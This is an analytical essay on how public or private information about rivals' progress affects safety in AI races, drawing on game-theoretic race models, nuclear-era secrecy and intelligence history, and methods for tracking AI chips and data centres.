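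In 2013 it was reasonable to think that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A laboratory that has trained several generations of models knows much more about its own capability, so the practical comparison today is between private and public information.

### Adding luck

The best team in that model wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their model of two states, the first state wins with probability

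1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time. If m is 10, it wins 95 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model gives the same results as *Racing to the Precipice*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution increases a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness, m, also determines whether public information makes the race safer than private information does. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 86 per cent of the time.

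The reversal happens because luck affects the two cases differently. Two states that know they are level will cut corners heavily if the slightest edge decides the race. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little, so both quickly restore their precautions. With private information, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps cutting corners, and luck now lets it win some of the time. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early version of the paper, described the 2013 result as depending on extreme assumptions. That seems fair, although the result still holds in races that a slight edge decides.

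Another of those assumptions was that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled the case where the loser's carelessness can cause one too, since a state that comes second in AI may still have a dangerous system. The risk then rises whatever the states know, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. They also found that even a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster will take fewer precautions if its rival cares less.

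The paper's historical cases fit its model but do little to test it. In the space race, for example, President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress before 1957 and gave the American satellite programme little urgency. After Sputnik showed that the two sides were close, he made it a priority, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. This shows that a visibly close race speeds states up, but the paper has much less evidence that it made them careless.

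The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and the country sharply increased its spending. But it had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

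According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, races become more decisive when a new technology is a new version of an existing one and developers can see how resources turn into results. AI seems to fit this description better now than it did in 2013. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, attributes most of the past decade's progress to training large neural networks with more compute and data. If he is right, and if the gap between the United States and China is only six to nine months, publicity may add to the danger. However, nobody has measured m for AI, and an unexpected new method could still change who is ahead.

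### Does a leader need to see its rival to be careful?

One objection is that secrecy doesn't help safety, because a leader that doesn't know how far along its rival is can't know that it has time to be careful. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons, later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build them, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

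The objection is correct when the leader is well ahead. In the pair with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster that it would avoid if it could see its rival. But a leader doesn't know in advance what it will find. If the rival turns out to be close, the leader will take fewer precautions than it would have taken without knowing.

The objection also treats one side knowing its rival's position as the same as both sides knowing each other's. Neither model covers a race in which only one side knows the other's position, but the 2013 formulas can be extended to one. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 have each chosen their precautions knowing only their own strength. The follower's safety level is 0.6, so its score is 1.2 minus 0.6, or 0.6. If the leader alone discovers this, it can raise its own safety level from 0.75 to almost 0.9 and still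 win, and the risk of disaster falls from 25 per cent to just over 10. If the follower alone discovers the leader's position, it can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.45, and the risk rises to about 55 per cent.

A leader that wants time for safety should try to learn about its rival without revealing its own position. This works only while the follower doesn't suspect that the leader is watching, and the follower has the same reason to spy. The leader must also use the time it has for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg's history, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A government that knows it has time can be careful, but the people running the project may have other reasons to hurry.

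### What kinds of openness help?

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates a developer's openness about source code, science, data and capabilities from its openness about safety techniques and goals. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good in the short and long run. Sharing code and science helps in the short run, but it could leave developers closely matched just as advanced AI arrives. The eventual winner's lead would then be too small for it to use any safety method that slowed it down.

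In the race models, information about a rival's position changes how states behave but not their capabilities. Bostrom worries that openness can also narrow the capability gap, because followers catch up by using what the leader publishes. Sharing methods could therefore make a race more dangerous even if luck played a large part in it.

According to Emery and colleagues, Bostrom warned that competitive pressure could lead companies or states to close off their development entirely, so that neither the public nor other well-intentioned people could oversee it. A laboratory that hides its work from a foreign rival may also hide it from outsiders who could spot a mistake.

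### When holding back is worthwhile

In the models so far, states choose how careful to be but never consider holding back together. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, examines when they would hold back. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risks. A careful country racing an accelerating one reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than a half.

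A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each country wants to be careful as long as the other is. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, the game changes at c = 2.

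| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

Even when c is 3, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. The shared cost is the same whether one country or both accelerate, so a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival has started.

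Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and meanwhile each country earns a return on the AI it already has. Let r be the return when both are careful and f the return to a country that accelerates alone. If both commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual care is stable when

(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(r − f)

If c is 1 in the example, r must exceed f by about 0.11 when AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, and by 1 when the chance is one in two. So in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard to sustain even earlier, since a country that accelerates alone will probably earn more from its AI in the meantime. A threat to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can help, but only if each country can detect cheating.

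*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which a state can gain by pausing even while its rival races. The paper is not yet peer reviewed. In the model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races gains speed but creates a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The risk depends only on the winner's choice, so a state that pauses and still wins avoids that risk for both sides.

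When the states are level, losing is worth nothing and luck plays a small part (0.1 on the paper's measure of technological uncertainty), the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. From about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that states cut fewer corners when effort is less certain to decide the race.

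A lead changes the thresholds as well. If one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than a racing follower could make up by skipping precautions, it will pause on its own once C exceeds about 1.4. The follower will join it only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. A state that knows it has a comfortable lead is therefore much more willing to be careful than either of two evenly matched states, but its caution may encourage the follower to race.

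Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a joint pause more likely, though they have not modelled this. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing American opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. These show concern, but not that leaders in Washington or Beijing think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

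*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, adds sabotage to the states' options. In its simplest game, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

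A shared risk deters racing only if it is large compared with the advantage of coming first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players race even though they expect to lose by it, because being second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there, because they don't change the payoffs. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, too, making A and B equally worse would not change the incentive to accelerate, which depends on the difference between them.

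In a coordination game, each state needs to know whether its rival is holding back. The earlier models left this out, and in *Racing to the Precipice* states learn how capable their rivals are instead. Proof that a rival is keeping to a careful pace can make it safe for a state to do the same, but proof that the rival is almost level may lead the state to speed up.

### Is a faster race steadier?

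Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about how fast development should move in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps fears a long period of ambiguity because states that can't tell what a rival has will assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises between 1945 and 1962. She therefore wants development to move quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a crisis might unfold and warning leaders how a rival could read their actions.

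Brundage draws his evidence from how AI companies already behave. Some used to hold back a finished model for many months, but two years later outside testers were getting days or weeks. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of this change, but points out that companies still release products with faults they could have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave governments little time to agree on standards.

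The race models support Brundage on speed. In every model that includes precautions, rivalry leads states to give up some of those precautions, and haste is not a benefit in itself in any of them. The companies he describes can see each other's releases and test scores and are often close together in the race, and these are the conditions under which the 2013 model predicts the most corner-cutting. Their behaviour is consistent with that model, but it can't show whether they would be more careful if they knew less about each other.

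Kreps has a better case on visibility, at least while luck still matters or the gap between rivals is wide. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in their final stage, so moving faster would bring states sooner to the point where visibility is most dangerous. It would also shorten the period in which, on the RAND model, restraint is easiest to sustain. However, most of these models leave out Kreps's main fear, a war that begins because one government misjudges another, so they can't show that a slow, secretive race would be peaceful, although they can show that a quick one is likely to be careless.

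Kreps and Brundage agree more on what to monitor than on how fast to go. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and watching energy use, and Brundage wants common safety standards that outsiders can check, starting with the large data centres. If the United States and China are close in the race, evidence that each is keeping to such standards would be more useful and less provocative than a comparison of their best test scores. But counting a rival's chips reveals how strong it is as well as whether it is hurrying. Coe and Vaynman see the same trade-off in arms-control inspections.

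## What did states hide, and what did they boast of, in the nuclear races?

Governments have opened many of their files on nuclear weapons, and these provide some evidence of how leaders behave in a race. In each of the five cases below, a state feared that a rival was close to a decisive weapon, or hoped to gain by misleading a rival about its own progress.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

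Scientists made the first attempt to hide nuclear research, before any government took much interest. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about how to set off a nuclear chain reaction. In January 1939, in New York, he heard that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If each split released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split further atoms, and a bomb might be possible.

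In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart pieced together what Szilard did next from the participants' letters and recollections. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep his uranium research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work.

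In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, telling him to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold the result, but now he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard still wanted to stay silent. He reasoned that the Americans would be able to read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read theirs, and that Joliot would eventually have to join them in keeping results secret.

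Szilard's friends proposed a system to Joliot. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. British physicists promised their support and the main American laboratories agreed, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. He also needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power, and a muddled news story had convinced him that the Americans were already leaking.

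In April his team, which was outside the agreement, wrecked it by publishing an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. A British physicist warned his government, three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he asked for secrecy one paper at a time. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, which is cheap, to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but gave way when a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and tried to build reactors with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

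Self-censorship also depended on authors seeing what their work implied. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection with bombs. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed sensitive papers for the journals. By then Germany was defeating France, and scientists who would have objected six months earlier accepted the review. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official history, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary.

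### A race against an opponent that had dropped out

Fear of Germany also drove the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on the Allies in 1943. He had seen no intelligence about their programme. He assumed, roughly correctly, that German physicists knew as much as he did, but he was wrong to assume that their government would act on that knowledge as his own did.

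That same month the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, the main reasons were that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other weapons needed the materials and workers. Germany kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

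The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't rely on this while any contrary report remained unexplained. A well-hidden German project would have left as little evidence as no project at all. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Even then Groves waited for the capture of the German scientists and their equipment.

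The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. The others carried on, and the target became Japan. The project had started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued despite evidence that Germany was not racing to build one. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistaken belief in a race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That figure is a guess about what the US government would have spent in peacetime, and the fear was reasonable until 1942, when the American and German programmes were still at a similar stage.

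American secrecy worked well against Germany. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) examines conversations that the British secretly recorded among ten captured German scientists. Most of them at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. One, Walther Gerlach, had said a few days earlier that all the information they had received about enemy work was "absurd". In February 1945, German intelligence sent a list of questions about heavy water and laboratory safety to one of its agents in America, who was secretly working for the FBI. The questions gave no sign that the Germans knew the Americans were already running enormous graphite reactors in Washington State.

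American secrecy worked partly because the Germans were complacent. They believed that they were ahead and that the Allies would want to buy their research after the war, so they had little reason to look hard at what the Americans were doing. Wellerstein also cautions that some of the men most likely to have known more said very little in the recordings.

### How Moscow found out

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, read some recent foreign journals. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and he noticed that no American had cited his paper and that nobody was publishing on fission at all. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and, as the news site Scientific Russia recounts, wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

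Anyone could have found the clue in TIME, which reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Otto Hahn, one of the chemists who had split uranium, also remarked on the missing papers, but only in captivity after the war.

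Missing papers are stronger evidence of a secret project when they all concern one subject. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a secret American project exists, and that such a project would make fission papers disappear nine times in ten. If he sees only that the journals have become thinner, which might happen half the time in wartime anyway because physicists are busy with other military work, he should raise his estimate to about 31 per cent. If he sees that one promising subject has vanished, which would otherwise happen only one time in 20, he should raise it to about 82 per cent. Flyorov knew the field well enough to see which subject was missing. But the gap had other possible causes. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason not to reply to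 a Soviet paper.

Groves seems to have understood the danger of saying nothing. In June 1944 he had a chance to feed Berlin a message through captured German agents, and his security staff wanted to report that the United States was doing no atomic research. According to his biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's essay, Groves overruled them and sent the names of some universities and scientists unconnected to the project, because he thought the Germans would find a small academic effort easier to believe than none. A careful German reader might still have wondered why Fermi was not on the list.

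Moscow could infer from silence that a project probably existed, but it relied on spies to learn how to build a bomb. At first their reports met with suspicion. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the material he received in 1941 was probably a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his scientists and his spies. The historian David Holloway, quoted in a review of his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, judges that Soviet spies understood the American effort in outline by early 1945.

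The spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains why the most useful part was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviets made plutonium the cheaper route to a bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, passed on the design separately, which reassured the Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trap. The scientists took that risk seriously because they expected to be shot if their first test failed.

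The Americans kept the same secrets from both Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany's spy networks in America were so badly compromised that it learned almost nothing, while the Soviet Union had informants inside the laboratories and learned a great deal. Well-placed spies therefore made more difference than the rules on classification. The American bomb project needed nearly every good physicist it could find, so it couldn't be selective in hiring, and the several agencies responsible for catching spies coordinated poorly. Hall, one of the Soviet informants, said he spied so that the Soviet Union would not face blackmail by the only country with the bomb, which means the monopoly that secrecy protected was part of his motive.

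Even with all this information, the Soviet Union didn't join the race in earnest until the Americans had used the bomb. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates Stalin's special committee on the bomb to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. During the war Stalin had other uses for scarce workers and materials, and reports that a rival was trying to build a weapon were much less persuasive than a working one.

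### Why did the Americans publish the Smyth Report?

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of the atomic bomb project, which it had spent years hiding. Henry Smyth, a physicist at Princeton, wrote it.

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, Smyth recalled that both those who wanted to reveal as much as possible and those who wanted to reveal as little as possible supported publication. The first group believed that citizens of a democracy needed to understand a weapon that would change world politics. The second, which included Groves, expected tens of thousands of former employees to start talking, and thought an official account would show them exactly where to stop. Groves asked Smyth to name more people, so that scientists wouldn't give away secrets while claiming credit for their work. Some officials also thought the Soviet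 Union would soon get most of the information anyway.

The Smyth Report left out more than it revealed. Groves and his advisers kept the basic nuclear physics but removed the engineering of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). The report had only two paragraphs on the plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Officials considered even the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, so sensitive that they planned to stamp it on the copies at the last moment, but in the rush hardly any copies were stamped.

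Smyth defended publishing the report by arguing that Hiroshima had already given away the most important secret, that a bomb could work, so any large industrial country with good scientists could build one in time. He thought that delaying a rival by a few months, or even a year or two, mattered little compared with an informed public debate. But the historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thinks the critics of publication were more right than wrong. Groves guarded the most advanced technical details, while the critics worried about the time a rival could save by knowing the general plan. Soviet engineers did use the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new staff, and they filled many of its gaps with material from spies.

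Gordin has the better argument about whether the report helped the Soviet Union. Whether publishing it was a mistake depends on how much a year or two mattered, and on whether Congress could have openly debated civilian control of atomic energy without it. Smyth doubted that Congress could.

### The test that Moscow kept quiet

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and announced nothing. According to Burr (2009), who follows Holloway, Soviet leaders didn't want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons programme, and they didn't know that Washington could detect a test.

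In 1948 and 1949, the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, although mid-1950 was possible. The CIA's analysts had paid little attention to evidence from its own agents, such as details of a factory in eastern Germany that produced a form of calcium used to make uranium metal. They repeated the 1953 estimate in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

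A separate organisation in the Air Force had meanwhile found the evidence. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The detection system had already produced 111 alarms, all with natural causes. This time more flights collected more dust, the British sent up their own planes, and the Navy found fallout in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists worked out that the dust came from a plutonium bomb. It was traced back, using weather records, to an explosion between 27 and 29 August.

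The Soviet plan nearly worked. The Americans had begun regular detection flights only that spring, and they might have missed a test held a year earlier.

President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he said that the American people were entitled to know about developments in atomic energy. According to the History News Network, the White House also wanted to speak before Moscow could boast. Truman did not explain how the Americans had found out, but the Soviets soon learned this from spies in the British Embassy.

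Once the secret was out, Moscow reversed its approach. Without admitting to a test, it tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. It had more to gain by seeming to have been strong for years than to have just caught up.

As Moscow had feared, the discovery helped to prompt NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in American military spending. American analysts also began to overestimate the Soviets. In October 1949 the Air Force judged that they could deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but by the end of 1951 they had only a handful of weapons ready to deliver. Concealment gained the Soviet Union less than four weeks, but it may have done little harm, since an open test would presumably have alarmed Washington too.

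### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November the Gaither Report, by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned of a coming gap between Soviet and American missile forces. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

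Khrushchev was bluffing. As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, the Soviets decided in 1958 against building large numbers of their first missile. American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but they covered too little of it to prove that the missiles weren't there. From August 1960 American satellites began to return film of much larger areas, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, remembered the figure as only four missiles at one site, against about 40 American missiles. By either figure, the missile gap that had worried Washington for four years did not exist.

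Ellsberg also concluded from the new estimate that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test but had chosen not to, which cast doubt on the belief that they were preparing to conquer the world. Like Compton in 1942, the analysts had worked out what a hostile government could do and assumed it was doing it.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech that showed Moscow that Washington knew the truth. Like Truman in 1949, he revealed the conclusion but kept secret how it had been reached. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev just after he had eased a crisis over Berlin, and treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of his response. That link is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. But the speech did make Khrushchev's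 weakness public, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for it.

Exaggeration gave the Soviet Union a few years of prestige that its forces didn't justify. It also gave the United States a reason to build missiles perhaps five years sooner than it otherwise would have, which left the Soviets further behind. A scare over bombers in the mid-1950s had a similar effect. American estimates credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, though in 1956 it had only 30 of the model that caused most of the alarm. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500.

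### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year, but did much of this in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't later prove what it had done. It obstructed inspectors for years, and there were none in the country from the end of 1998 to November 2002.

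In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and gave these weapons as their main public justification. The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading governments set up to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

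After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do if he kept inspectors out. Iran and Iraq had fought a long war in the 1980s, in which Iraq used chemical weapons. Saddam's strategy resembles the deterrence by doubt that Baliga and Sjöström modelled, but the United States was watching the same signals as Iran. Uncertainty that might make Iran hesitate also made the United States more inclined to attack.

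By late 2002 Saddam had decided to cooperate more fully, and officials hurried to remove traces of the old programmes before inspectors could find them. The Americans overheard some of this activity and took it as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Once a state has a reputation for concealment, others can mistake its attempts to comply for further concealment.

Saddam gave his explanation as a prisoner, so it is weak evidence, and Iran was not his only concern. Coe and Vaynman emphasise his fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to attack him. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi programmes, gives more weight to confusion within the regime. On her account, some of the ambiguity was not strategic, because officials kept hiding things after being ordered to cooperate.

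The analysts' earlier mistakes probably mattered too. In 1991 inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western governments had believed. The Soviet test of 1949 had also surprised them, several years before the fears of a bomber gap and a missile gap. An agency that has missed one weapons programme has good reason to assume the worst about the next, and a state with nothing to hide may suffer for it. Openness doesn't always help such a state. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did. The Soviet Union assumed the Americans would cheat and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

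### From nuclear weapons to AI

Five well-known cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Historians write about secrets that came out and threats that turned out to be imaginary, but they can't study secrets that were never discovered. The United States appears in all five cases, partly because its archives are unusually open. Governments also sometimes judge their rivals correctly, and *Are you really in a race?* suggests the naval race before the First World War as a possible example.

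These cases are better evidence about secrecy and mistaken fear than about preventive attack. Only the Iraqi case ended in a preventive attack, and Iraq was far weaker than its attacker. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme during its four years of nuclear monopoly, but it felt little urgency because intelligence estimates put the Soviet bomb years away. Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, such as those at Vemork, Osirak and Natanz, are separate evidence.

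The largest difference between the nuclear races and AI is that private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them. In this respect, the companies have more in common with the physicists of 1939 than with the Manhattan Project. Joliot refused to stop publishing because he needed credit and money and didn't trust his competitors to hold back, and a company today could give the same reasons for not delaying a release. But a company's customers, including foreign governments, can try its products, whereas nobody could buy access to the reactors at Hanford. A government might learn more about a rival's AI by using it than the Germans learned about the bomb in six years.

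Commercial secrecy also makes a lack of publications harder to interpret. Flyorov noticed the silence of American physicists because they had a strong tradition of openness until they stopped publishing in 1940. AI companies already have business reasons to keep their methods from competitors, so an absence of papers is weaker evidence of a secret state project now than it was then. It would be more suspicious if a leading company stopped releasing products, or if several well-known researchers stopped appearing in public at the same time.

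Espionage could matter more or less in a race to AGI than it did for the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas would help a rival less if progress comes mainly from using more compute, and that a spy can't easily pass on a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. It also argues that spies in private companies are likely to face lighter penalties and care more about money than Fuchs and Hall did. But stealing a model's weights could help a rival more than the American bomb design helped the Soviet Union, because the thief needs only enough compute to run the model, while the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and a whole industry.

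AGI might also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Dust from the 1949 Soviet test proved to sceptical officials that the bomb existed, and showed what it was made of and roughly when it had gone off. A laboratory could train a much more capable model without leaving any comparable evidence, and outsiders who suspected it might disagree for months about what the model could do.

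## How much AI progress could a state hide, and how much is hidden now?

A state would struggle to hide the computers that train frontier AI models, but it could easily hide what the models can do. Most public knowledge of the computers comes from researchers who study satellite images, building permits and sales records. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more, so a rival government probably knows at least as much as these researchers.

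### Chips, buildings and electricity

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes purchases easier to trace. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

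Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI had located sites that hold 15 per cent of those chips, though it looked only for large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an older dataset of more than 500 machines and estimates that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

Once researchers find a large site, they can learn a lot about it. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI studied Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, using land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated that the site had cost $18 billion to build and drew about 691 megawatts.

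Cooling equipment distinguishes a large data centre from other buildings, but smaller sites can use the kind found in hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | Usually |
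| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

These judgements assume that nobody has disguised the site. They also rely heavily on one test, in which a computer classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. Unlike an office, a data centre draws the same power day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the utility's records to see the pattern.

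Satellites will miss more computing power as chips improve. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site will do the work of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

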